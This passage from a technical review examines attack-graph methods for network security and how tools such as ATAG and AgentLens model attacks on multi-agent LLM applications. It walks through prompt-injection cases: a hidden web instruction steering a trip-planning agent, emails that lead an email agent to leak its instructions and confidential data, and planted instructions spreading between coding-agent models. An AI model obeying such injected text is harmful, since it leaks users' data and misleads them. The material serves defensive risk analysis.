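Saha uses the stored lengths to break such circles. If the engine found the NFS Shell route first, write access to the shared folder has length 3, changing the workstation's programs has length 4, and root rights there have length 5. The circular derivation, from root rights back to changing the programs, therefore has length 6. Because this is longer than the stored length of 4, the engine ignores that derivation and marks both facts in the circle for deletion.

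A longer support isn't always circular, however. The `mountd` route to write access has length 5, against 3 for NFS Shell, but it doesn't depend on NFS Shell. If the administrator blocks NFS Shell, the engine first marks write access for deletion. A second pass then restores any fact that has a support whose conditions all still hold, so write access and everything that follows from it return through `mountd`.

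The policy check uses "not", so granting someone permission to read a file can remove a violation, and withdrawing permission can create one. The engine therefore turns possible additions into possible deletions at the "not", and vice versa.

Saha timed the method on simulated networks, four of them with the same arrangements that Ou and colleagues had used in 2006. The table shows the time for an update as a percentage of the time to compute everything from scratch:

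| Change | Fully connected | Two linked halves | Ring | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one machine | 9.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Remove one machine | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Add 100 connections | 9.9% | 9.8% | 73.2% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| Remove 100 connections | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Deleting a fact takes more complicated logic than adding one but is far faster, because the engine only follows stored links, whereas for additions it has to evaluate rules. Fast deletion suits administrators who want to know what a patch would achieve, since a patch mostly deletes facts. Saha's interface lets them delete a fact from the displayed graph and see the effect before they change the real network. For additions, updating the graph instead of rebuilding it saves the most time in the fully connected network, which also takes longest to build from scratch.

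If deletion also took under 1% of the time of a full rebuild on the largest supply-chain network, it would take about three minutes instead of almost five hours. Nobody appears to have tested this. Saha's networks were much smaller, and the paper doesn't report how much memory the stored dependencies need. It leaves testing on a real enterprise network to future work.

### Other ways to update a graph

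Other researchers have developed update methods for different situations, also without testing them on a company's working network. *Efficient Update on Exploitation Graphs for Vulnerability Analysis* (2007) presents an algorithm that inserts new exploits into an existing graph. The algorithm is supposed to take much less time than regenerating the graph, but the only evidence for this is a single case study.

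Portable devices pose a harder problem because whole networks can join and separate several times a day. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (Salayma, 2023) models a patient who walks into a clinic with a smartphone and a smartwatch. Salayma stores the graphs in Neo4j, a graph database, and doesn't use Datalog. When the patient arrives, the program adds the new connections under a separate label, works out which devices can now reach each other, and extends the attack graph. When the patient leaves, the program deletes the additions.

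The attack graph changes as the patient moves through the building. On the first floor, the phone can reach a workstation and a kiosk over Bluetooth, and there are eight attack paths from the phone to the clinic's database. On the second floor there are two. There are none on the third floor, because the machines there don't use Bluetooth and the firewall blocks other connections from the phone.

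Finding the new connections on the first floor took 1,681 database operations, compared with 201,529 for the whole network. Deletion again took fewer operations than addition, with 131 to separate the networks and their attack graphs. However, the test network had only a few devices.

Salayma's printed update query would also miss routes that enter the clinic over a new link and continue over an old one, because for ordinary network traffic it follows only chains made entirely of new links. This made no difference in the test because the firewall blocked all such routes. Saha's method avoids this error by combining new facts with old ones.

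A graph can also change in response to signs of an attack. *Ontology-based Attack Graph Enrichment* (Saint-Hilaire, Cuppens and colleagues, 2022) connects a MulVAL graph to a security monitoring system. When an alert arrives, the program uses the alert's address, port and protocol to find the vulnerability in the graph that the attacker is probably exploiting. It then looks up the vulnerability's other effects in an ontology and adds them to the graph without running MulVAL again. The ontology is a structured description of vulnerabilities, based on a design from the US standards agency NIST.

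In their test with three virtual machines, the attacker wants to disrupt a city's bus service. The original graph has a long path through stolen administrator credentials. After an alert about a flaw in Windows remote access, the program updates the graph to show that the flaw can also crash or restart the machine, which gives the attacker a much shorter path.

This path depends on a rule, written in advance, that connects a restart to overcrowded buses. A crash was also a known possible effect of the flaw, so a more complete initial graph could have included the path before any attack began. Saint-Hilaire and colleagues give no timings, and their method adds paths but doesn't remove those that a patch has closed.

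Callahan and colleagues address the period between the disclosure of a flaw and the release of a patch. Their program searches for a set of permitted connections that lowers the risk while keeping as much useful traffic as possible. It has to compare many versions of the same network, and a full risk calculation is too slow for this, taking up to 100 seconds for one version of a network with 128 machines.

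The program therefore averages two simpler measures. One is the total damage the attacker could do if every step with any chance of success worked. The other is the risk on the most dangerous path, calculated as damage multiplied by probability of success. In the tests, this average ranked the versions in the same order as the full calculation, apart from small reversals between nearly identical settings.

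The test networks were simulated data centres with invented flaws. On the largest, with 432 computers and 181 network devices, the program typically took about half an hour, and at most 50 minutes. That may be fast enough for a flaw that will remain unpatched for days. Callahan and colleagues expect runs that start from the previous solution to be much faster, but didn't measure this.

### Gaps in the rules

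Up-to-date facts about the network don't help if no rule covers the attack. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* covers work up to 2021 and lists 38 publications that extend MulVAL, 21 of which define new attack rules. Together with the original version, they provide 257 interaction rules for attacks. Almost two-thirds of these rules come from three publications, on enterprise and industrial networks, networked 3D printers and machine-learning systems.

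The survey compares the rules with MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attack techniques by the attacker's immediate aim. A technique that serves several aims counts once for each:

| Attacker's aim | Techniques | Covered by MulVAL rules |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 9 | 5 |
| Run code | 10 | 5 |
| Steal credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Gain higher privileges | 12 | 4 |
| Move to other machines | 9 | 3 |
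| Take data out | 9 | 3 |
| Damage or disrupt systems | 13 | 4 |
| Gather data | 17 | 3 |
| Explore the network | 25 | 3 |
| Keep access | 18 | 2 |
| Avoid detection | 37 | 3 |
| Control captured machines remotely | 16 | 0 |
| Research the target | 10 | 0 |
| Prepare tools and infrastructure | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 205 | 42 (20%) |

Some of these gaps matter little for an attack graph. Researching the target and preparing tools mostly happen outside the network, and avoiding detection doesn't by itself give the attacker access to another machine. But even with these three aims and remote control excluded, the rules cover only 39 of the remaining 136 techniques, or 29%. Coverage is higher when techniques are weighted by how widely attackers use them. The covered techniques account for 34% of the cases in which ATT&CK links a known group of attackers to a technique.

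On the other hand, the survey counts a technique as covered even if the rules describe only one way of carrying it out. An attacker may use another way that no rule describes. The survey concludes that MulVAL isn't yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

Loading all 257 rules won't necessarily give an organisation this coverage either. The survey's examples write `vulExists`, which states that a machine has a flaw, with three, four or five arguments. Datalog treats these as different kinds of statement, so rules from different publications may not work together until someone rewrites them in a common form.

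It is unclear whether anyone still maintains MulVAL's standard rules. The documentation dates from 2016. The program evidently still runs, since researchers used it in 2025 and 2026 for the supply-chain extension and the website graphs, but both teams added their own rules. A company that adopts MulVAL should expect to maintain the rules itself.

### Extracting rules from threat reports

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate them from text. The survey lists two early attempts, from 2017 and 2021, that used published descriptions of flaws. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses threat reports, in which security companies and researchers describe real attacks. Language models also drafted the rules for the website graphs, but from general knowledge of attacks instead of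 reports.

To begin the extraction, a language model lists the steps of the attack, then works out what each step requires and achieves. It works out these conditions and effects once from the passages around the step and once from the whole report, then merges the results and translates them into a fixed vocabulary of 139 kinds of statement. A second model looks for broken connections, such as a condition that no earlier step produces, and repairs them. An ordinary program then writes one Datalog-style rule for each effect. For example, if the attacker can run code on a machine and the machine can contact the attacker's server, the attacker can download a harmful file to the machine.

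Hou and colleagues tested this on 20 reports containing 334 attack steps. It fully recovered 300 of the steps, partly recovered 32 and missed 2. With half credit for partial matches, its average score per report was 94.9%, compared with 82.2% for the best of three earlier systems.

A usable rule also needs the right conditions and effects, which the system extracted less accurately. On average, 85.3% of the conditions and effects it extracted were correct, and it found 77.8% of those it should have found. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 80.9% but fell to about 52% for two reports. In one of them, the system merged two separate ways of infecting a computer.

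The stages help. GPT-5.2 alone, prompted to produce the complete result in one step, scored 51.3% on four of the reports, compared with 94.5% for the full system. But these four were among the easiest for the full system, which averaged about 77% on the other 16.

The rules led from the starting facts to the attacker's goal in 19 of the 20 reports. This shows that the extracted steps usually fit together, but not that the rules would predict attacks on a company's network. Hou and colleagues took the starting facts and goals from the same reports as the rules, and the repair stage had already searched for missing connections. A rule that omits a necessary condition would also make the goal easier to reach.

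The one failure came from the report's assumption that one Windows machine could manage another remotely. The system treated this as something the attacker had to achieve. The repair stage then invented a step to achieve it, but that step had an unmet condition of its own.

Another report summarised several ransomware campaigns, and the system gave machines from different incidents the same name, `victim_host`. The rules then combined a step against one victim with a step against another, producing a path that the report doesn't describe as a single attack. An attack graph should find new combinations of steps, but only where the steps can follow one another in the same network.

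These names also make the rules harder to reuse. A MulVAL rule has variables that can stand for any machine, while the examples Hou and colleagues print refer to particular ones, such as `victim_host`. To apply such a rule, a company would first have to decide which of its machines the name can stand for. The vocabulary does include remote control of captured machines, for which the survey found no MulVAL rules. But experts wrote it largely by hand, and they would have to extend it when a new technology brings conditions it can't express.

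## Representing AI agents as parts of the graph

MulVAL can include a new technology in a graph only after someone writes facts and rules for it. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) provides these for applications in which several AI agents work together. ATAG, short for "AI-agent application threat assessment with attack graphs", keeps MulVAL's engine and has four modules. The Agent Modeler describes the application, the Vulnerability Mapper looks up known attacks on the language models behind the agents, the Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL, and the Attack Graph Analyzer scores the agents and the attack paths.

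### Agents and channels as input facts

The Agent Modeler starts from a description of the application and identifies the agents, the connections between them and the agents that deal with the outside world. Gandhi and colleagues call ATAG semi-automated, and they don't describe a program that extracts this information from an application's code. The Vulnerability Mapper then adds facts about the models and their weaknesses. Together, the two modules use nine kinds of input fact:

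| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(Agent)` | The agent receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent(Agent, Output)` | The agent delivers the final result, as text or as an action |
| `execCode(Agent, Tool)` | The agent has this tool |
| `hacl(From, To, Data, Channel)` | One agent passes data directly to another |
| `dataFlow(From, To, Data, Channel)` | One agent's data reaches another indirectly, for example through shared storage |
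| `externalInteraction(From, To, Service, Data)` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine(Agent, Model)` | The agent runs on this language model |
| `vulExists(Model, Attack, Technique, Impact, Severity)` | A known attack works on this model |
| `missingGuardrail(Agent, Guardrail)` | The agent lacks this guardrail |

Some of these names mean something different in ordinary MulVAL, where `hacl` is a permitted connection between machines and `execCode` means that the attacker can run code on a machine. In the agent graph, a flaw belongs to a model instead of a machine, so one `vulExists` fact applies to every agent that runs on that model.

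A channel can be short-term memory, long-term memory that lasts from one run to the next, or a direct link from one agent's output to another's input. The preprint's rules don't depend on the type of channel, so they treat text that stays in long-term memory for weeks the same as text that an agent passes on immediately. The rules also don't use the facts about tools, so MulVAL would treat an agent that can make payments the same as one that can only look up the weather if their other facts matched.

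The graph includes a guardrail only when it is missing. Plain Datalog has no "not", so a rule can't require that an agent has no input filter, but it can require a fact stating that the filter is missing. If an analyst forgets to check an agent and so never writes the `missingGuardrail` fact, the graph will be the same as if the analyst had confirmed that the guardrail was there.

### The vulnerability database

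MulVAL's original developers could take the effects of flaws from a public database. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started the LLM vulnerability database. Their preprint describes 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. The project's public page, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, lists the same three papers, from 2023 and 2024, and invites other researchers to submit records.

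Each record names an attack, the model version on which it worked, and the tools and permissions the model had. It classifies the attack under two public catalogues, the OWASP list of common weaknesses in language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It also gives the attack's severity, its source, its success rate if the source reports one, and whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, one record describes an attack that uses a poisoned file in a collection of documents the model searches. The attack has a success rate of 64% on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct and a medium severity of 4.0.

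Attack, technique and model version together identify a record. If a company replaces the model behind an agent, the `llmEngine` fact changes and the old `vulExists` facts no longer match. The attack then disappears from the graph, even if the new model has the same weakness and nobody has tested for it. If a provider changes a hosted model without renaming it, the old record still matches, even though the model now behaves differently.

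Ordinary software flaws also depend on the version, but their catalogues are far more complete. The shorter of ATAG's two attack scenarios requires three different attacks, and with 44 records for 37 model versions, at most three versions can have three or more records. For an application that uses a single model, almost any change of model would therefore leave the graph empty, and an administrator could mistake this lack of data for safety.

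The `vulExists` fact also omits the database's fields for tools and permissions. If an attack worked only because the model could call an outside service, ATAG would still apply it to an agent that can't call one, unless a rule separately checks for outside contact.

### The trip planner

Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two applications running on crewAI, a multi-agent framework. One is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. `citySelection` extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. `travelResearch` searches the internet for hotels, restaurants and sights. `itineraryGeneration` turns the results into a travel plan. All three use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

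In the attack, the traveller's request contains an added instruction to favour a certain website. `citySelection` passes it on, and `travelResearch` visits the site, where hidden text recommends a dangerous location as a pleasant place to go. `itineraryGeneration` then includes the location in the plan. Three interaction rules describe this chain. The one for `citySelection` is, with the variables renamed and the conditions reordered:

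```
vulnerableToPromptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, 'Malicious_Link_Injection',
              'LLM_Jailbreak', Impact, Severity).
```

Input sanitization is a filter that removes suspicious instructions from incoming text, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. MulVAL derives one fact for each agent:

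| Step | Agent | Conditions | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `citySelection` | It receives the user's request; it lacks input sanitization; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; the link-injection attack works on GPT-4o-mini | Vulnerable to prompt injection |
| 2 | `travelResearch` | Step 1; `citySelection` passes data to it; it sends requests to the internet; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; an attack that causes harmful outside contact works on GPT-4o-mini | Vulnerable to excessive agency, meaning that it can be led to act beyond its task |
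| 3 | `itineraryGeneration` | Step 2; `travelResearch` passes data to it; it delivers the final result; it runs on GPT-4o-mini; an attack through retrieved content works on GPT-4o-mini | Vulnerable to misinformation |

The graph has 12 input facts, 3 rule applications and 3 derived facts. Only one rule application leads to each derived fact, so there is a single attack path, and removing any of the 12 input facts blocks it. If a developer adds input sanitization to `citySelection`, an analyst deletes the `missingGuardrail` fact. Step 1 then fails, and so do steps 2 and 3, even though `travelResearch` and `itineraryGeneration` have not changed.

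The result is too reassuring. `travelResearch` still reads the internet and could come across a page with hidden instructions during an ordinary search, even if no one tampers with the user's request. The preprint's rules can't derive this attack because their only starting point is the agent that receives the request. The facts include the flow of data from the internet to `travelResearch`, but no rule uses it.

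ATAG's example also has no fact stating where the attacker starts. In ordinary MulVAL, the analyst specifies this, usually as the internet. In ATAG's rule for `citySelection`, attackers can already add text to the request, and Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how an outsider could add text to somebody else's request. The traveller might paste in text that the attacker prepared, for example, but the graph shows the same path whether or not that is likely.

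### The email responder

The other application answers emails automatically. An `orchestrator` receives a user's request, such as dealing with the day's emails, and delegates the work to four agents. The `fetcher` retrieves emails, the `categorizer` sorts them by type, the `prioritizer` assesses their urgency, and the `drafter` writes and sends replies. All five use GPT-4o-mini.

The attacker sends two emails that contain instructions for the agents. The first one pressures the `categorizer` into revealing its own instructions, which the `drafter` then includes in its reply. From this reply the attacker learns how the application works. The second email gets the `drafter` to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send details of them to the attacker. Six rules produce six derived facts:

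| Agent | Derived fact | Earlier derived facts required |
|---|---|---|
| `orchestrator` | Vulnerable to prompt injection | None |
| `fetcher` | Vulnerable to fetching a malicious email | Prompt injection |
| `categorizer` | Vulnerable to manipulation by stress | Malicious email |
| `categorizer` | Vulnerable to miscategorizing an email | Malicious email |
| `drafter` | Vulnerable to leaking instructions | Prompt injection, manipulation |
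| `drafter` | Vulnerable to leaking data | Prompt injection, miscategorization, leaked instructions |

The trip planner's graph is a chain, whereas this one splits at the `categorizer` and rejoins at the `drafter`. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that hierarchical applications may offer an attacker several paths with alternative goals. Here, an attacker who only wants the instructions can stop at the fifth fact. The rule for leaking data requires both branches, so blocking either one would remove the data leak from the graph.

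In reality, the second email might not depend on the first. The attacker uses the first email only to learn about the application, while the second acts on the `drafter`. Someone who already knows or guesses the design could send the second email straight away. The rules, however, turn the order of events in one attack into a logical requirement. If the company switches to a model that resists pressure but keeps the other weaknesses, the manipulation rule fails. Because the leak depends on that rule, the graph then shows no data leak, even though the second email may still work.

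The graph's starting point is also questionable. It is the `orchestrator`, which receives the user's request, but the attacker's text arrives by email through the `fetcher`. If developers filter the `orchestrator`'s input, the whole graph disappears, even if the filter doesn't check incoming emails.

### Scoring agents and paths

The Attack Graph Analyzer calculates each agent's risk score by multiplying the number of its direct and indirect interactions in the graph by the success rate of the attack on its model. The number of interactions represents the harm that a compromised agent could do. If every attack in the trip planner has a success rate of 0.8, `travelResearch` scores $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ because it exchanges data with two agents, and each of the other agents scores 0.8.

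Counting interactions is a crude way to measure harm. In the email responder's graph, the `orchestrator`, `fetcher`, `categorizer` and `drafter` each have two interactions, counting both directions, so the `drafter` gets no extra weight even though it can search the mailbox and send messages to outsiders. An agent that controls payments but works with only one other agent would score even lower.

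Attack paths have a different score. The score of a derived fact $f$ is

$$R(f) = \max_r \; w_r \prod_c R(c).$$

Here $r$ ranges over the rule applications that lead to $f$, and $c$ over the conditions of $r$ that are derived facts or known attacks. For a known attack, $R(c)$ is the success rate. The factor $w_r$ is a score for the rule itself. ATAG reads this score from a file, and the preprint gives no values for it.

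Suppose the three attacks on the trip planner have success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and every $w_r$ is 1. The scores are then 0.9 for prompt injection, $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for excessive agency and $0.72 \times 0.5 = 0.36$ for misinformation. These rates are invented, and Gandhi and colleagues report no scores for either application. The database record for leaking instructions from the email responder lacks the success rate that the formula needs.

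When several rule applications lead to the same fact, ATAG uses only the highest score. This underestimates the total chance of success but avoids counting a shared cause twice. In the earlier example of a web server with two routes to the files, ATAG gives 0.40, which is closer to the correct 0.48 than the 0.64 that the simple rules give.

Shared causes still distort the result where a rule needs several derived facts. Data leakage in the email responder requires prompt injection directly, but two of its other conditions also depend on prompt injection. The formula multiplies in the same success rate each time. If all success rates are 0.8 and every $w_r$ is 1, the scores are:

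- $0.8$ for prompt injection
- $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for fetching the malicious email
- $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ for manipulation and for miscategorization
- $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ for leaking instructions
- $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ for leaking data

The attack has only six steps, so even if they were independent, the probability that all succeed would be $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$. The formula gives less than half of that because it counts prompt injection four times and the malicious email twice.

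### Success rates on a shared model

Multiplying success rates is correct only if the steps succeed independently, which is doubtful when every agent runs on the same model. Zhang and colleagues noticed the same problem with exploits that an attacker reuses on several machines.

If three agents run on the same model and an attack has an average success rate of 0.8, multiplying the rates for the three agents gives the chain a success probability of $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. But if 80% of the texts an attacker might write always work on this model and the other 20% never do, any text that gets past one agent gets past all three, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.8.

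Less extreme differences between texts also raise the figure. If half of the texts always work and half work 60% of the time, the average is still 0.8, but the chain succeeds with probability $(1 + 0.6^3)/2 \approx 0.61$. In general, if a text's success rate on the model is $p$ and each agent responds to it independently, then

$$E[p^3] \geq (E[p])^3,$$

so multiplying the average rates never gives too high a figure in this case.

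The trip planner's steps use three different attacks, so its score could be too high or too low. With three rates of 0.8, the probability that all three succeed can be anywhere from 0.4, if no two attacks ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always succeed or fail together. The email responder is closer to the case of a repeated attack, since three of its six rules use the same database entry, for text that gets a model to ignore its earlier instructions. If these three steps always succeed or fail together and the other attacks are independent, the three count as one attack, and the probability that every step succeeds is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, almost four times ATAG's score.

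These errors can change which path an administrator fixes first. A path with two steps on different models, each with a success rate of 0.75, scores 0.56 and ranks above the three-step path that scores 0.51. If the same texts work on all three agents on the shared model, the longer path is actually more dangerous.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) identifies strong independence assumptions as a common drawback of attack graphs and combines its estimates in a Bayesian network instead. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into objectives that must all succeed, such as manipulating the model and getting the data out. It rates each objective by its easiest method of attack, then gives the whole attack the rating of its hardest objective rather than multiplying the ratings. If three objectives each had a success rate of 0.8, the equivalent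 result would be 0.8, the highest possible probability that all three succeed.

The success rates may not apply to an agent. The database's example of a 95% rate comes from an attack that adjusts its text by random search, possibly with several restarts. The attack needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which someone who emails a company's agent doesn't see. But Gandhi and colleagues cite research in which agents with web access were more vulnerable than the models on their own, so the published rates could also be too low.

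### Evidence from the case studies

Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks, which few researchers have done for an attack graph. They conclude that ATAG captured every weakness and path they demonstrated, but they had written the rules for these two scenarios, so this result was almost certain. One of the database records even lists the email responder as its source, so the attack on that application supplied a fact from which ATAG derived that the attack was possible. The case studies show that MulVAL can express such attacks, but not that it can predict one that nobody has tried.

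Testing the graph's predictions would require applications that weren't used to write the rules, and attack attempts both on paths the graph allows and on agents it shows as safe. The preprint has neither, so it reports no false positive or false negative rates. It also doesn't report how many attempts the two attacks took.

Another weakness is that ATAG derives the fact "vulnerable to misinformation" from the name of an attack in the database, when only a test can show whether a particular itinerary would mislead anyone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, warns against inferring consequences from attack names. It recommends stating which system property an attack is supposed to violate and checking that the harm actually occurs.

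Treating a guardrail as either present or absent can understate or overstate the risk. Suppose a filter stops 90% of malicious emails. If the analyst records the filter as present, the graph shows the attack as impossible. But an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, if the attempts are independent. If the analyst records the filter as missing because it is imperfect, the graph is the same as it would be with no filter, even though the filter stops most attempts.

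Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications to future work. Listing the attack paths may be an obstacle, because the Attack Graph Analyzer lists every path and the number of paths can grow exponentially. The derivation is unlikely to be one. The rule for data leakage involves three agents, so 30 agents allow at most 27,000 combinations, and far fewer if most agents don't communicate.

The printed listings would not reproduce the graphs without corrections. Two of the trip planner's agents appear under both full and shortened names, which Datalog treats as different agents. The rule for excessive agency uses one variable for two data types, so the types must match, but the facts give them as `json` and `text`. For the email responder, the facts omit the `categorizer`'s model and reverse the direction of the `fetcher`'s contact with the mail server, so MulVAL could not trace the attack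 past the `orchestrator`. The published graphs presumably come from corrected files.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that MulVAL's great advantage is that users can add their own rules. They cite a 2013 comparison of seven attack-graph tools, which found MulVAL the easiest to extend, and later work on mobile networks, cloud systems and containers. They also cite *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, which shares three authors with ATAG.

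The paper's own rules partly support the argument. Each scenario has a rule that derives vulnerability to prompt injection from a different attack. If an analyst loads both sets of rules, either attack can start either scenario, so MulVAL can find combinations that the paper doesn't describe.

But ATAG's rules name particular attacks, so they are much less general than MulVAL's original rules. A new attack has no effect on the graph until someone writes a rule for it or classifies it under an existing name. The number of rules could therefore grow with the number of known attacks, which MulVAL was designed to prevent. Having language models draft the rules, as Stevanovic and Wachter did, takes less work, but the rules may not be accurate.

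The team presented ATAG on 3 June 2026, according to AsiaCCS's *Full Program* (2026). The abstract of the published version, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026), reports three applications instead of the preprint's two. It repeats the preprint's claim that the case studies demonstrate an ability to model attacks and generate graphs, and mentions no error rates.

### Other graph models of agent applications

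Other researchers have built graphs of agent applications without MulVAL, and some extract the graph from the software. *Agentproof* (2026) does this to check the workflows of applications built with crewAI and three other frameworks. The researchers tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote to include typical defects. They note that the results show how well the tool finds such defects, not how common the defects are in real applications. The evaluation also covers the accuracy of the extraction, which matters because an extraction error makes everything derived from the graph unreliable.

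The strongest evidence comes from *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests the paths that its graph predicts. The program reads an agent's source code and turns its functions, tools and memory into nodes. Edges show which component calls another or passes data to it. The program attaches known and suspected weaknesses to the nodes, along with any guardrails it finds, and records what each guardrail checks. It then looks for paths from places where outside text can enter to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file. Finally, it tries each path on the running agent with the guardrails in place.

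Lv and colleagues applied this to five widely used coding agents:

| Agent | Predicted paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 44 |

The ratio of vulnerabilities to paths is 63% overall but ranges from 42% for Aider to 100% for Goose. An unconfirmed path could still be a real vulnerability, because the program limited each test to five messages and a better attempt might have succeeded. The whole process took about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have identifiers in the public CVE catalogue, which ordinary scanners and attack-graph tools also use.

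One of the twelve supports the assumption, in ATAG's rules for channels, that an attacker's text can spread from one model to the next. Aider, which is widely used, can use one model to plan a change to a program and another to carry it out. Lv and colleagues confirmed that instructions planted in a project's files can pass from the planning model to the editing model.

To measure what AgentLens misses, Lv and colleagues also collected 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. AgentLens found 15 and reported no false positives. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found at most two of the 20 in any of three attempts, so AgentLens's success doesn't seem to come from the model's memory of published flaws. Unlike ATAG, AgentLens needs the application's source code and a copy that it can safely attack.

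Van hamme and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, but with attack trees that an analyst draws by hand. An attack tree starts from a harmful outcome and branches into the ways of causing it. The researchers rate each attack method's chance of success as low, moderate or high given the existing protections, which allows for guardrails that are only partly effective.

In one example, a customer emails hidden instructions to a company's assistant to obtain other customers' data. The risk is 9, or "very high". Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the risk unchanged, because the agent can still send the data out by email or in a chat message. Restricting who the agent can email and removing links from its messages lowers the risk to 3, or "moderate", even though the hidden instructions are as likely to work as before. ATAG could represent the loss of an outside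 contact by deleting a fact, but it cannot represent a contact that remains and has become harder to misuse. The ratings in MATRA rest on expert judgement, and Van hamme and colleagues have not yet applied the method to several agents that communicate. They also acknowledge that it may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses similar trees that include defences, and combines attacks on the model with conventional attacks on the system around it.

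*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of graph to investigate incidents. It connects an application's fixed parts, such as its models, tools and long-term memory, to a record of each run, including the agents' goals, decisions and actions. An investigator can trace a suspicious action back to the text that caused it, then trace forward to see what else that text affected. Investigators often can't tell from an ordinary log whether an agent deleted a file because of a legitimate request or a poisoned document. The graph also shows when harmful text saved to memory in one session influenced an action in a later one, a delay that ATAG's rules don't cover. Li and colleagues reconstructed four composite attacks on OpenClaw, one of which spread between agents. They don't predict attacks, so their results can't be compared with those of ATAG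 or AgentLens.

Some failures would be hard to represent in any monotonic graph. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which agents keep triggering costly actions without an effective limit. A Datalog program stops once it has no new facts to add, and repeating a paid request adds none. MulVAL could derive that an agent can make the request, but not that the agent will repeat it until the money runs out.

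## Connecting agents to the accounts, software and machines around them

ATAG's graph of the email responder ends when the `drafter` leaks data. In a real company the attack could continue, because the `drafter` uses a mail account, runs on a machine and depends on third-party software packages. It may also have connectors, programs that let it use business systems such as a customer database. None of ATAG's nine kinds of fact specifies an agent's account or machine. The closest is the name of an outside service, such as a mail server, that the agent exchanges data with. The graph therefore can't show how an intruder on an employee's laptop could reach the agent, or how someone who has misdirected the agent could reach the payroll system.

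### Agents that act under someone else's account

Many systems decide what to allow by checking which account makes a request, but an agent can act through a different account from that of the person using it. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, gives an example from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's program for building agents, where an agent's maker can have it connect to other systems with the maker's own credentials. If the maker has access to sensitive cloud data and a junior employee is allowed to use the agent, the employee may obtain data that their own account can't open, because the cloud service checks the maker's permissions.

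This requires no software flaw. The employee has permission to use the agent, the maker set up the connection on purpose, and the maker needs the data for work. Different teams may review these settings and each find nothing wrong.

Other settings make the problem worse. If the maker lets anyone with a link use the agent, an outsider without an account gets the same access. A colleague who can edit the agent can change its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials. The agent may also start an automated workflow that runs on stored credentials of its own, and that workflow may start another. By then, there may be no system checking the permissions of the person who made the request.

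Agents can also have accounts of their own. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, manages such accounts through a shared template called a blueprint. The monitoring company Datadog warns that one blueprint can be linked to many agent identities and their privileges, so an attacker who takes over the blueprint may gain all of them.

### Attack-path products

Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound Enterprise, a program that maps accounts and permissions and searches the map for attack paths. An extension for Microsoft's agents was in preview in July 2026, according to SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026). In Shamir's example, the extension would show a path from the junior employee to the agent, then to the maker's account, then to the cloud data. It draws the link from the agent to the maker only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the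 caller's permissions.

These are the company's claims, and Shamir reports no test of how many predicted paths work. Some may not, because an agent whose only connector is to a document store won't necessarily let a caller reach everything else that its maker can reach. The model may also refuse the request.

The extension will also miss some paths. SpecterOps leaves out relationships that it can't yet collect reliably, such as who shares a connection and who may only run a workflow. Agents built in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, were still missing in July. Shamir's list of relationships covers who may use or edit an agent, but not who can place text where the agent will read it. The graph would therefore have no starting point for an outsider who emails a prompt injection to a private agent. ATAG, by contrast, follows text between agents but leaves out their accounts.

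Microsoft makes similar claims for Defender, its security suite, advertising "detailed attack path analysis" of how weak spots in Foundry agents contribute to wider risks. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft's April 2026 documentation listed an inventory and search queries, but no management of their security settings. It also described a map view showing an agent's related attack paths. The June version of the page no longer mentions the map, although Microsoft's training course *Implement security for AI*, from the same month, still covers attack paths from agent identities.

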